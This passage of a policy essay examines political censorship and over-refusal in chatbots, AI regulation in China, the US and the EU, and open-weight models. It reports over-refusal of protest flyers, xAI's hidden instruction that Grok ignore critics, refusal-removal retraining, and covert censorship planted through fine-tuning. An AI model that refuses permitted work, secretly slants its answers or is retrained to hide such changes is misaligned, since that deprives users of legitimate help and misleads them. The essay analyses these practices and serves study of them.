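State media in the training data is a poor explanation for the refusals to write flyers. The Board made its requests in English, where Waight and colleagues would expect Chinese state media to have less influence than in Chinese. The refusals also don't look like loyalty to the governments. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi, but whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support one of the restrictive governments or its leaders, it answered no, usually citing human rights.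 The training data could still have an indirect effect. A model trained on many reports of Thais imprisoned for insulting the king may learn to treat criticism of him as dangerous.

Caution about users' safety fits the results better. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which are less likely to get someone arrested. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive places. The Board stresses that its requests came from Australia, where such a flyer is legal. But the flyer prompt referred to a protest in Thailand, for example, and didn't mention Australia, so a model that saw only this text could reasonably have supposed that the user was in Thailand.

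Even then, refusing is a bad way to protect someone. A protester in Bangkok probably knows more about the risk than the model does, and can decide whether to take it. The model could write the flyer and add a warning about the law. A refusal takes away that choice, and also denies help to the exile in Brisbane who faces no such risk.

Concern about breaking local laws could also contribute to refusals, since all six developers tell users to obey those laws, and Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. But a country's laws are a poor predictor of refusals in individual cases. Turkey punishes people who insult its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every requested flyer against Erdoğan. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, but the models refused about 24% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 11% for the other four permissive places.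 Perhaps the models treat anything related to China as sensitive.

A developer could also have written a rule against criticising certain leaders. This is quite plausible for DeepSeek, given China's legal requirements, but nobody has produced evidence of such a rule at an American company. Google faces the same laws and political pressures with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, yet one refused 30% of the requests about restrictive countries and the other refused none. The difference looks more like an unplanned result of how Google trained each model than a company policy. The Oversight Board thinks weak patterns may come from training data and more consistent ones from later training, but says it can't determine the cause. It wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has affected an answer.

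The remedy depends on why the models refuse. If the cause is general caution, developers can probably train their models to treat all leaders alike, as Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast already do without refusing any flyers. Those two models were also more willing than the others to write about violence against leaders, so developers would have to check that they had reduced only the unjustified refusals. If a government had asked for the refusals, better training wouldn't help until the company was willing to refuse the request.

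### Should developers remove state media?

The slant that Waight and colleagues found would be hard to correct by removing state-coordinated text before training. Blocking official websites would accomplish little, because only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, and the rest had spread to other pages. A developer would have to compare each document's text with state articles, and most matching documents share only some passages with one. Deleting the whole page could remove independent reporting or criticism of the quoted passage.

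Removal would also leave the model with less information about what governments say. Up to 24% of the documents about some Chinese leaders and institutions would disappear, so a student who asked what the Communist Party means by "people's democracy" might get a worse answer.

Removing state-influenced text from training data would do the most harm in small languages. Waight and colleagues expect state media to have the most influence where a language has little training text and most of its speakers live in one country. In a language like Turkmen, a developer who removed everything the state had shaped might not have enough text left to teach a model to write well. The remaining text would also still contain too little criticism of the government, because journalists were afraid to publish it.

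Developers could instead have the model translate each question into English and answer from what it learned from English text. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove the visible differences between answers in different languages without removing the influence of powerful institutions. It would also make the model rely on English-language writers for every country, and English text may not contain a good answer to a question about a village election in Vietnam.

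Adding training text is probably better than removing it. Developers could include more work by exiled journalists and independent scholars, and translate good reporting into languages that lack it. They could also record which documents came from a state script, so that the model learns whose claims they are. Someone who asked in Chinese whether China is a democracy could then read the Party's definition, learn that it is the Party's, and see why other people reject it.

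## What happens when governments regulate what AI systems say?

Under Chinese law, officials decide which AI answers are acceptable. European law mostly requires companies to study and reduce the risks their systems create. A proposed US policy would treat secret ideological steering as consumer deception. The proposal targets covert conduct, but it relies on an idea of accuracy that officials would have to interpret.

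The table compares the main rules. FTC stands for the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

| | China | United States (FTC proposal) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden? | Content that threatens the state or the social order, among other things | Steering a model towards objectives users don't expect, without telling them | Manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and neglect of serious risks |
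| Who judges? | The internet regulator | The FTC, then the courts | The European Commission and national authorities, then the courts |
| What must the company disclose? | Its data and methods, to the regulator | Any unexpected objective, prominently, to users | Risk assessments and audits, plus data for researchers |
| How can it challenge a decision? | Administrative review or a lawsuit, with little prospect of success | By defending itself in court | By suing in the EU or national courts |

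### China's two refusal tests

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. These services must uphold the Core Socialist Values and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The measures also prohibit content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, which many democracies restrict too. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

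In February 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published detailed requirements for this assessment. The company prepares at least 500 questions that its model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not refuse. It then tests the model on at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. A national standard that builds on these requirements took effect in November 2025.

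A model that refused everything would therefore fail. The questions it must not refuse have to cover China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

The limit on refusals does less for openness than it seems to, because another test requires at least 90% of the sampled answers to be free of prohibited content. If a user asks how China chooses its leaders, a refusal may count against the company, but an answer that calls the process undemocratic probably would too, so the safest answer is the official one. This may partly explain why some Chinese models now answer more political questions but give the government's view.

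Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused only about 36% of their sensitive questions in Chinese, far below 95%. This may be partly because they did not use the regulator's questions, and because a model can answer many sensitive questions acceptably by repeating the official position.

A maximum rate of over-refusal is still a good idea, and neither American nor EU law sets one. A government that wanted open answers could use the same kind of test with questions written by independent experts, and publish the questions afterwards. It would still have to decide which questions are legitimate, but that is easier than deciding which answers are true.

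Chinese companies must explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to the authorities on request, but the public learns much less. A company could in principle ask for administrative review of a decision or sue, but the courts answer to the same Communist Party as the regulator, and a company that needs approval for its next model has little reason to try. Users can complain about an answer that breaks the rules, but have no comparable way to complain that the rules kept a true answer from them.

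### The American government as a customer

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, models should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Under the second, they should be politically neutral, and developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

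The order is much less neutral in its choice of examples. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression online, point out that it names critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. A model trained to favour a conservative doctrine would also break the neutrality principle, but all the order's examples come from the left.

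The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that requires agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and collect documents from sellers, such as a model card, which describes a model and its limits. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. The order lets sellers meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing the system prompt.

Officials judge truth and neutrality under this order, but only for models the government buys. Even the three groups accept that the order may well be lawful for those purchases, because a government can generally choose which speech it adopts as its own. A company that disagrees can give up the contract. The order could still affect a developer's other customers, since the developer may find it cheaper to change one model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

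### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC's proposal goes further because it would cover products sold to the public. It responds to another executive order, from December 2025, which told the agency to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency published it in July 2026 as the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

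The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC has already used this power against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, including DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer".

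The new argument starts with what AI companies promise. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC says that companies have explicitly or implicitly promised "output that faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives", within technical limits, so consumers reasonably expect accurate answers. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* quotes the FTC as adding that consumers have "no basis to believe" that undisclosed ideological objectives distort the output. A company that secretly steers its model towards such objectives is therefore likely to deceive them.

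Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that the FTC has no similar objection to hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limitations. The agency is concerned with companies that deliberately steer their models, whether out of conviction, under public pressure or to avoid liability under a state law.

A company can avoid the charge of deception by telling users what it is doing. The notice has to be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence in the terms of service isn't enough. The further the system's objective departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

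Kevin Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who once advised a former FTC chair, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the theory is narrower than the FTC's rhetoric suggests. It covers claims about AI models and does not make a liberal answer deceptive in itself. A company could openly sell a "woke" chatbot. But the FTC finds an implied promise of ideology-free answers in almost any AI product, so a company can break a promise it never stated.

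That makes the theory very broad. Moriarty notes that users might equally expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's, or to keep their data secure. The FTC's own precedents may not support implied promises on this scale. In an earlier case about International Harvester tractors, the FTC refused to treat silence alone as deception because the concept would then have almost no limits.

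The FTC's attempt to override state laws is weaker still. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which legislators replaced in May 2026. The new version takes effect in January 2027 and covers automated systems used in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It requires documentation and notices, and applies existing state law on discrimination. Federal law usually overrides a state law only if Congress says so, if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. If complying with Colorado's law changed a model's answers in a way users didn't expect, the company could tell them so and obey both state and federal law. Moriarty thinks the FTC relies on the obstruction argument, which courts have narrowed, and doesn't argue it with much force.

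### Supporters and critics

The proposal's supporters have a good case when the steering is secret and specific, as when xAI instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. In its footnotes, the FTC quotes xAI advertising Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", and the instruction contradicts that claim. Users would have been misled about the product even if every remaining source was accurate. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

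FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls the proposal "an important step" but says it overlooks foreign governments that influence models from outside. FDD, the think tank that counted state-aligned sources in chatbot answers, wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on a hostile state's sources. It compares this disclosure with what existing rules require of advertisers who pay for endorsements.

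The comparison is fair, and a label doesn't require anyone to rule on whether a claim is true, but somebody would still have to decide which sources need one. FDD names Turkey and Qatar along with China, Iran and Russia as countries that shape AI answers, and it counted Al Jazeera as propaganda in its earlier study. If a federal agency adopted such a list, the penalties for deception would depend on a contested judgement about news outlets.

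The FTC's proposal drew opposition from "all sides of the political spectrum", according to CyberScoop. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) that the FTC can't police facts without also restricting opinions, because no rule separates the two cleanly. The foundation's lawyer Zac Morgan says the Constitution forbids the agency to act as the "Federal Truth Commission". In *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), Free Press, a group on the left, accuses the agency of suppressing views the administration dislikes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that some state laws threaten free speech but urges it to use its own powers with restraint.

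Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation make the most detailed case. They point out that every chatbot depends on people's choices about which answers are better, so there is no earlier, unbiased version for the FTC to compare it with. A fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but a chatbot's overall behaviour can't be called "accurate" any more than a search engine's ranking can.

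This objection is strong against a general standard of accuracy but weaker against the Grok instruction. Although all models involve choices, companies hide only some of them, and nobody has to define a perfectly neutral chatbot to see that xAI told Grok to ignore certain critics.

The three groups also argue that the First Amendment protects those choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The groups ask readers to imagine the FTC ordering any newspaper with an undisclosed ideology to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer because newspapers claim to report the truth, which few people would call consumer protection.

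The comparison with newspapers is persuasive for editorial slant but less so for concealment. Readers usually have some idea of a newspaper's politics and can see what it printed. A chatbot user sees one answer and can't tell whether the next user got a different one. But the proposal warns of developers who correct "historical injustices" in the facts or pursue "so-called 'equity'". These examples point in one political direction, which makes it hard to believe that the FTC cares only about concealment.

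The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that more than a decade of research contradicts the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. For example, if a hiring system has learned from old decisions to underrate qualified women, correcting it improves accuracy and reduces discrimination. The two aims can conflict in other cases, so a regulator would have to examine the particular system before calling a correction a distortion.

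The FTC also offers little evidence about what consumers expect. According to the three groups, it cites no surveys or complaints. In its footnotes, the FTC quotes Anthropic describing Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure", which differs from xAI's promise of "unfiltered answers". People who choose between these products may well know that companies design them with different aims.

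### A disclaimer or the system prompt?

Critics think requiring disclosure is part of the problem. American law lets the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. A notice that a company has put ideology above accuracy, they argue, is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. A developer that trained its model to avoid ethnic stereotypes would have to describe this as a departure from the truth, even if it sincerely believed the opposite.

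The three groups would accept a law requiring some other disclosures, such as model cards or published system prompts, because these state facts and don't make the company confess to an ideology. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. The groups think benchmark scores are not yet reliable enough for a law to require them, though a company could use them to support its advertising.

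Publishing a system prompt would expose an instruction like Grok's, but not steering done in training, because that isn't written in the prompt. To detect such steering, the FTC would need internal company documents or tests that show a consistent pattern. Even a consistent pattern might be accidental, as with the uneven refusals to write protest flyers.

### Pressure without a judgment

The FTC took comments on the proposal until 31 July 2026, and CyberScoop reported in August that the agency was still considering whether to go ahead. Even a final version would not have the force of law, and the FTC would have to persuade a court that a particular company had deceived consumers. The three groups point out that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to enforce a policy statement on internet freedom against the cable company Comcast. A court overturned the FCC's order in 2010 because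 a policy statement gives an agency no new power.

An investigation costs a company money and attracts bad publicity even before the case reaches court. The FTC concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", so a cautious developer might change its system's answers to avoid being the test case. When officials use this kind of informal threat to influence speech, Americans call it jawboning.

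The three groups expect the FTC to apply the policy selectively. They note that the government took no action against xAI over Grok's altered answers and gave the company a $200 million defence contract soon after one of the worst incidents. By contrast, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its products. The contrast is suggestive but not conclusive, because the dispute with Anthropic was partly about the terms on which the military could use its models and had nothing to do with the FTC.

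Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had already tried a similar approach in July 2025, when he threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* reports that Bailey called the ranking "objectively" wrong and a misrepresentation to consumers. He cited the American embassy's move to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives.

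Those facts are relevant to the ranking, but it also depends on how much an embassy counts against a speech or a dinner guest, and people will disagree about that. A chatbot might do better to explain the disagreement than to produce a ranking, but an official who threatens the company with a fraud investigation is enforcing his own opinion. Bailey never sued, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI changed the answer because of him, although FIRE argues that the threat alone must have put pressure on the company.

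Bailey had earlier represented Missouri in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19. Both episodes involve officials pressuring private companies about speech that the government could not ban directly. FIRE proposes a law requiring federal officials to disclose their communications with online services about content moderation. The law would not stop the pressure, but it would let users and courts see it.

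Other attorneys general have made stronger claims under consumer law. Utah, Texas and Arkansas accused Snap, the company behind Snapchat, of calling its My AI chatbot safe for young people even though the chatbot gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from parents. The states can compare a specific promise with what the product did, without having to take a position on a political dispute. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson nevertheless objected on First Amendment grounds when his agency referred a complaint about Snap to the Justice Department. Moriarty finds his objection hard to reconcile with the new proposal, although the complaint is not public.

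### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use techniques people cannot consciously perceive, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It applies when a system materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, even if the company did not intend the distortion. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

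Like the philosophers' accounts of manipulation, this definition concerns how a system influences people, not whether its opinions are correct. A chatbot that exploits a lonely user's attachment to sell harmful pills could break the rule even if most of what it says is true, while one that openly argues for a bad policy would not. Because the ban requires significant harm, it keeps officials from policing ordinary political persuasion, but it would probably also miss a hidden instruction that slants a few answers.

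However, the ban covers manipulation by an AI system, so it doesn't apply to most attacks on chatbots, in which someone manipulates the system. A propagandist who plants false articles for ChatGPT to find isn't selling or operating an AI system, and OpenAI isn't using a manipulative technique when its model relies on those articles.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act by signing it. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Harmful manipulation here means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

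Persuasion is the difficult part of that definition. A model that can write a convincing speech can help an honest campaign as well as a covert one. If a developer made its model bad at argument, both campaigns would lose a useful tool. Watching for covert conduct, such as running thousands of false identities, would affect the honest campaign much less.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, deals with planted falsehoods more directly. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. The designation brings additional duties, which apply from January 2027.

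OpenAI will have to assess the serious risks its service creates, including those to elections, public security and fundamental rights. Under the DSA, the assessment must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service by outsiders, which would include networks like Pravda. OpenAI must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds and submit to independent audits.

It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT its designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers, since many conversations never involve a web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI also has to assess, and that even if it doesn't, the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. If regulators took a narrower view, they might scrutinize a false claim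 that ChatGPT found on a web page but not the same claim if the model learned it in training.

The DSA doesn't make lawful falsehoods illegal, and the Commission is supposed to judge a company's precautions, not its individual answers. But the phrase "negative effects on civic discourse" is vague, and a company worried about a fine could refuse every question about an election. As a partial safeguard, the law says companies must also protect freedom of expression and media pluralism, so excessive refusals and the disappearance of honest publishers count as risks too. How well this works will depend on whether the Commission ever criticises a company for blocking too much.

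The DSA will let researchers check some of this for themselves. Approved researchers have a right to request internal data to study these risks, and others can access data that is already public. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the organisation AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Similar research on ChatGPT could show how often ordinary users receive planted falsehoods, which none of the audits so far could measure. OpenAI will also have to publish a register of the advertisements it shows, so that outsiders can look for covert commercial influence.

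OpenAI can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU's courts. But a small newspaper that vanishes from ChatGPT's answers may have no formal way to complain under the DSA, because the law's appeal procedures were written mainly for platforms that host users' posts.

EU officials judge speech more directly when they sanction Russian media than they do under the Digital Services Act, which leaves the company to choose and defend its own measures.

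### A hidden instruction and a disputed fact

Suppose a developer secretly tells its chatbot to leave out criticism of the company's owner. The FTC's theory fits well here, because the company has hidden a fact about its product. In the EU, the AI Act's ban would apply only if the instruction caused significant harm, but auditors or researchers might discover the instruction under the DSA. In China, secrecy would make little difference, and an instruction to leave out criticism of Xi Jinping would help the company comply with the law.

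Suppose a developer trains its chatbot to say that vaccines do not cause autism. A World Health Organization committee reached that conclusion in 2025 after reviewing 31 studies and five meta-analyses. But Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now calls the statement "not an evidence-based claim". If the FTC agreed with the CDC, it could describe the training as undisclosed ideological steering. A later administration could say the same of a developer that had followed the current government's advice.

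The European Commission would also need some view of what is true about health to judge whether a company has reduced risks to public health. It would review the company's system as a whole, leaving more room for disagreement over a single answer, but officials with firm views could still use these reviews to push every chatbot in the same direction.

The FTC could avoid most of this problem by limiting its policy to cases where a company secretly broke a specific public promise about its product. The hidden instruction about the owner would violate that policy if the company had advertised an unfiltered chatbot. The vaccine answer would be allowed unless the company had promised to follow the government's advice. Companies could respond by promising less, so the policy would work better if they also had to publish certain facts, such as the system prompt.

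## Do open-weight models help or hurt?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so these models help people get around both political censorship and safety rules. A developer can leave some dangerous technical knowledge out of a model before releasing it, and users can't easily put it back. But this would be a bad way to deal with political falsehoods.

### What a download allows

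Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several benefits: users' data stays with them, they can adapt the model to their work, and no company can change or withdraw it. Researchers can therefore repeat a test on the same model years later. They can also study its activations or retrain it as an experiment, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2.

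The weights alone leave a lot hidden, though. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full recipe for its data. No one can read a list of forbidden topics from the weights either, so auditors still have to question the model.

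*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds the subjects a model refuses to discuss. The software writes the start of the model's reply, as if the model had begun to list subjects it must avoid, and lets the model continue. It then checks whether the model refuses each subject, and uses the refused ones to look for more. On Tulu 3, whose safety training data is public, it found about 30 of the 36 topics in that data. The researchers could also run it on Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model, because Anthropic let users write the start of a reply. Audits like this one don't strictly need open weights, but on a closed model they depend on a feature the company can remove, while weights that people have already downloaded remain available to test.

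### Retraining DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, with China's political censorship built in. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* points out that this could interfere with answering ordinary financial questions, such as what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan. The American search company Perplexity wanted to use R1 in its own products, but eWeek quotes Perplexity's team as saying it couldn't do so without first reducing the bias and censorship.

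In February 2025, Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version of R1. The company had identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. *R1 1776*, the model's information page, describes a test with over 1,000 sensitive questions, in which people and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. It also reports that the model reasoned as well as it had before retraining.

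*R1dacted* (2025) ran a larger test of R1 1776, using 10,030 questions that the original R1 had censored. R1 1776 refused none of them. To assess accuracy, the paper compared its answers with those of the original R1, which answered almost 98% of the same questions when given a simple jailbreak. On a sample of 600 questions, one AI judge rated the original model's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and another in 62.5%. For example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. According to one of the judges, both claims are false.

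The judges only picked the better of two answers, so these figures don't show how often R1 1776 is wrong. They do suggest that Perplexity taught the model to answer but didn't make it more reliable.

Rager and colleagues also found that a smaller version of R1 1776 answered freely at full precision, but some of the refusals came back when they compressed it by storing each weight with fewer digits. People often compress models to run them on cheaper computers, so some users who thought they had an uncensored model probably didn't. Perplexity had not found this problem with its fixed set of questions, but outsiders could find it because Perplexity had published the weights.

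Retraining can also add censorship. Another experiment in *R1dacted* mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Chinese model, Qwen 2.5. The retrained model censored 191 out of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little. Someone could do this to a popular model and republish it under a harmless name, and the usual benchmarks would not reveal the change. Anyone who downloads a modified model therefore has to trust whoever modified it.

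### Models that no longer refuse

Censorship of topics like Tiananmen Square and safety rules about topics like explosives are both easy to remove because developers usually add them after the main training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that later training typically puts only a thin "wrapper" around what a model can do, and a little more training can undo it.

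NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method so that they don't refuse requests, up from about 600 in 2024. Making one used to take an expert, but free tools now automate most of the process. The number of listings is a poor measure of the number of users, since one person can publish many versions. Evidence of harm is still anecdotal, because nobody can monitor a model on a private computer. For example, one person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack in the United States.

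People also have good reasons to want such models. Security researchers use them, and the police could use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the tools, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable. He has a point about politics, as the uneven refusals to write protest flyers show. His argument is much weaker for bomb-making, because there is no benefit in having a wide choice of suppliers for that.

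### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned something, removing its refusals won't reveal it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea with knowledge about biological weapons, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with exam questions on related subjects such as how viruses spread between mammals.

The filter used a list of keywords, such as "pathogen". The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the documents for the main training and 9% of those for the final stage. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept nearly half. If the classifier was right, the keyword list alone removed almost one harmless document for every harmful one.

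The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the threat. The filtered models resisted this for the full 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred. Filtering did not visibly harm the models' abilities outside biology, and it used less than 1% of the training computation. But each of these attacks took only about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and a government or a rich criminal group could continue retraining for months.

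The filter failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract with its question. The filtered models did well because they could still understand what they read. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text helped, but combining retraining with supplied text defeated every defence the researchers tried. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right paper doesn't gain much from the model. That seems fair for a single fact but less so for a long project, where a model could help someone connect and apply many papers.

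Another method, adding false biology to the training data, mostly failed. It often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the models still learned the subject's language from the false documents.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar on one of the strongest open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's ability to attack software had risen steadily during training, although nobody had tried to teach it. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security exercises in later training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

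On Moonshot's own test, the model gets a program's source code and a hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to write a working attack. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the cuts to the security material, the score would have risen by about 57 percentage points, and the cuts prevented only about a sixth of that rise.

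An independent test confirms that much of the ability remained. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model did as well as Anthropic's closed June 2026 model, Mythos 5, at attacking three simulated company networks. Kimi refused none of the tasks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

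Filtering probably worked so much better in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. First, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start, while Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained Kimi K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned. Second, the subjects are different. A fact about a virus may appear in only a few thousand papers, but a model that understands programs well enough to repair them has most of what it needs to attack them, and Moonshot could hardly remove that knowledge without ruining the product.

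Moonshot aimed only to avoid pushing open models beyond what closed ones could already do. It also published the scores with and without the cuts, which Maier calls rare. Other developers could easily do the same.

### Refused knowledge and missing knowledge

A company can turn off a model's refusals for a vaccine laboratory, but that won't help if the model never learned virology. Such a model may also invent an answer instead of saying it doesn't know. It can still use text supplied in a prompt, which weakens filtering as a safeguard but lets a scientist give the model the papers it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies with closed models could train on filtered data and connect trusted users to a database of the missing material.

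Training-data filters, like classifiers, suit technical subjects on which experts can agree what to remove. They suit political claims less well. A keyword filter meant to remove the claim that the killings in Bucha were staged would also remove fact-checks, court reports and news stories about Russian propaganda. O'Brien and colleagues list other difficulties with filtering web text, including the number of languages, the cultural biases of moderators and the fact that harm depends on context. All of these are worse in politics than in virology.

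Filtering also wouldn't protect a chatbot that searches the web. If the chatbot finds a page from the Pravda network, any false claim on that page enters its prompt, as the abstract did in the biology test.

The worst problem with filtering is that a government could use it to censor a model. Perplexity could retrain R1 to discuss Tiananmen because DeepSeek had taught the model to avoid the facts but had left many of them in place. If DeepSeek had removed every mention of the killings from the training data, Perplexity would have had to teach the model that history from scratch. Filtering is useful against weapons because it is hard to undo by retraining, and censorship done this way would be hard to undo for the same reason. Users could still supply the missing history through a search, but only if they knew to look for it.

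### The case for closed models and the case for open ones

A company that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, run classifiers, ban users, repair weaknesses and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Closed models also get jailbroken. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google. But those companies can fix the problem for every user at once.

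The same control lets a company change answers without its users noticing. Anthropic's hidden restrictions in Fable 5 depended on the company running the model itself, so nobody outside could inspect it. A government can also get a subject dropped from a closed model by persuading just one company, but it can't reach copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

Open models also serve people whom large companies ignore. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava diseases without an internet connection.

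Defenders of computer systems sometimes need a model that won't refuse. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself during a breach. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous hacking and biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos still thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital takes longer.

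For now, open models offer less choice than they seem to, because the best of them are Chinese. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. People outside China can therefore end up with a model that avoids discussing Tiananmen but helps with hacking, roughly the reverse of what most of them would choose. They can retrain the model, as Perplexity did, but most will use it as it is.

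### How much time does restricting access buy?

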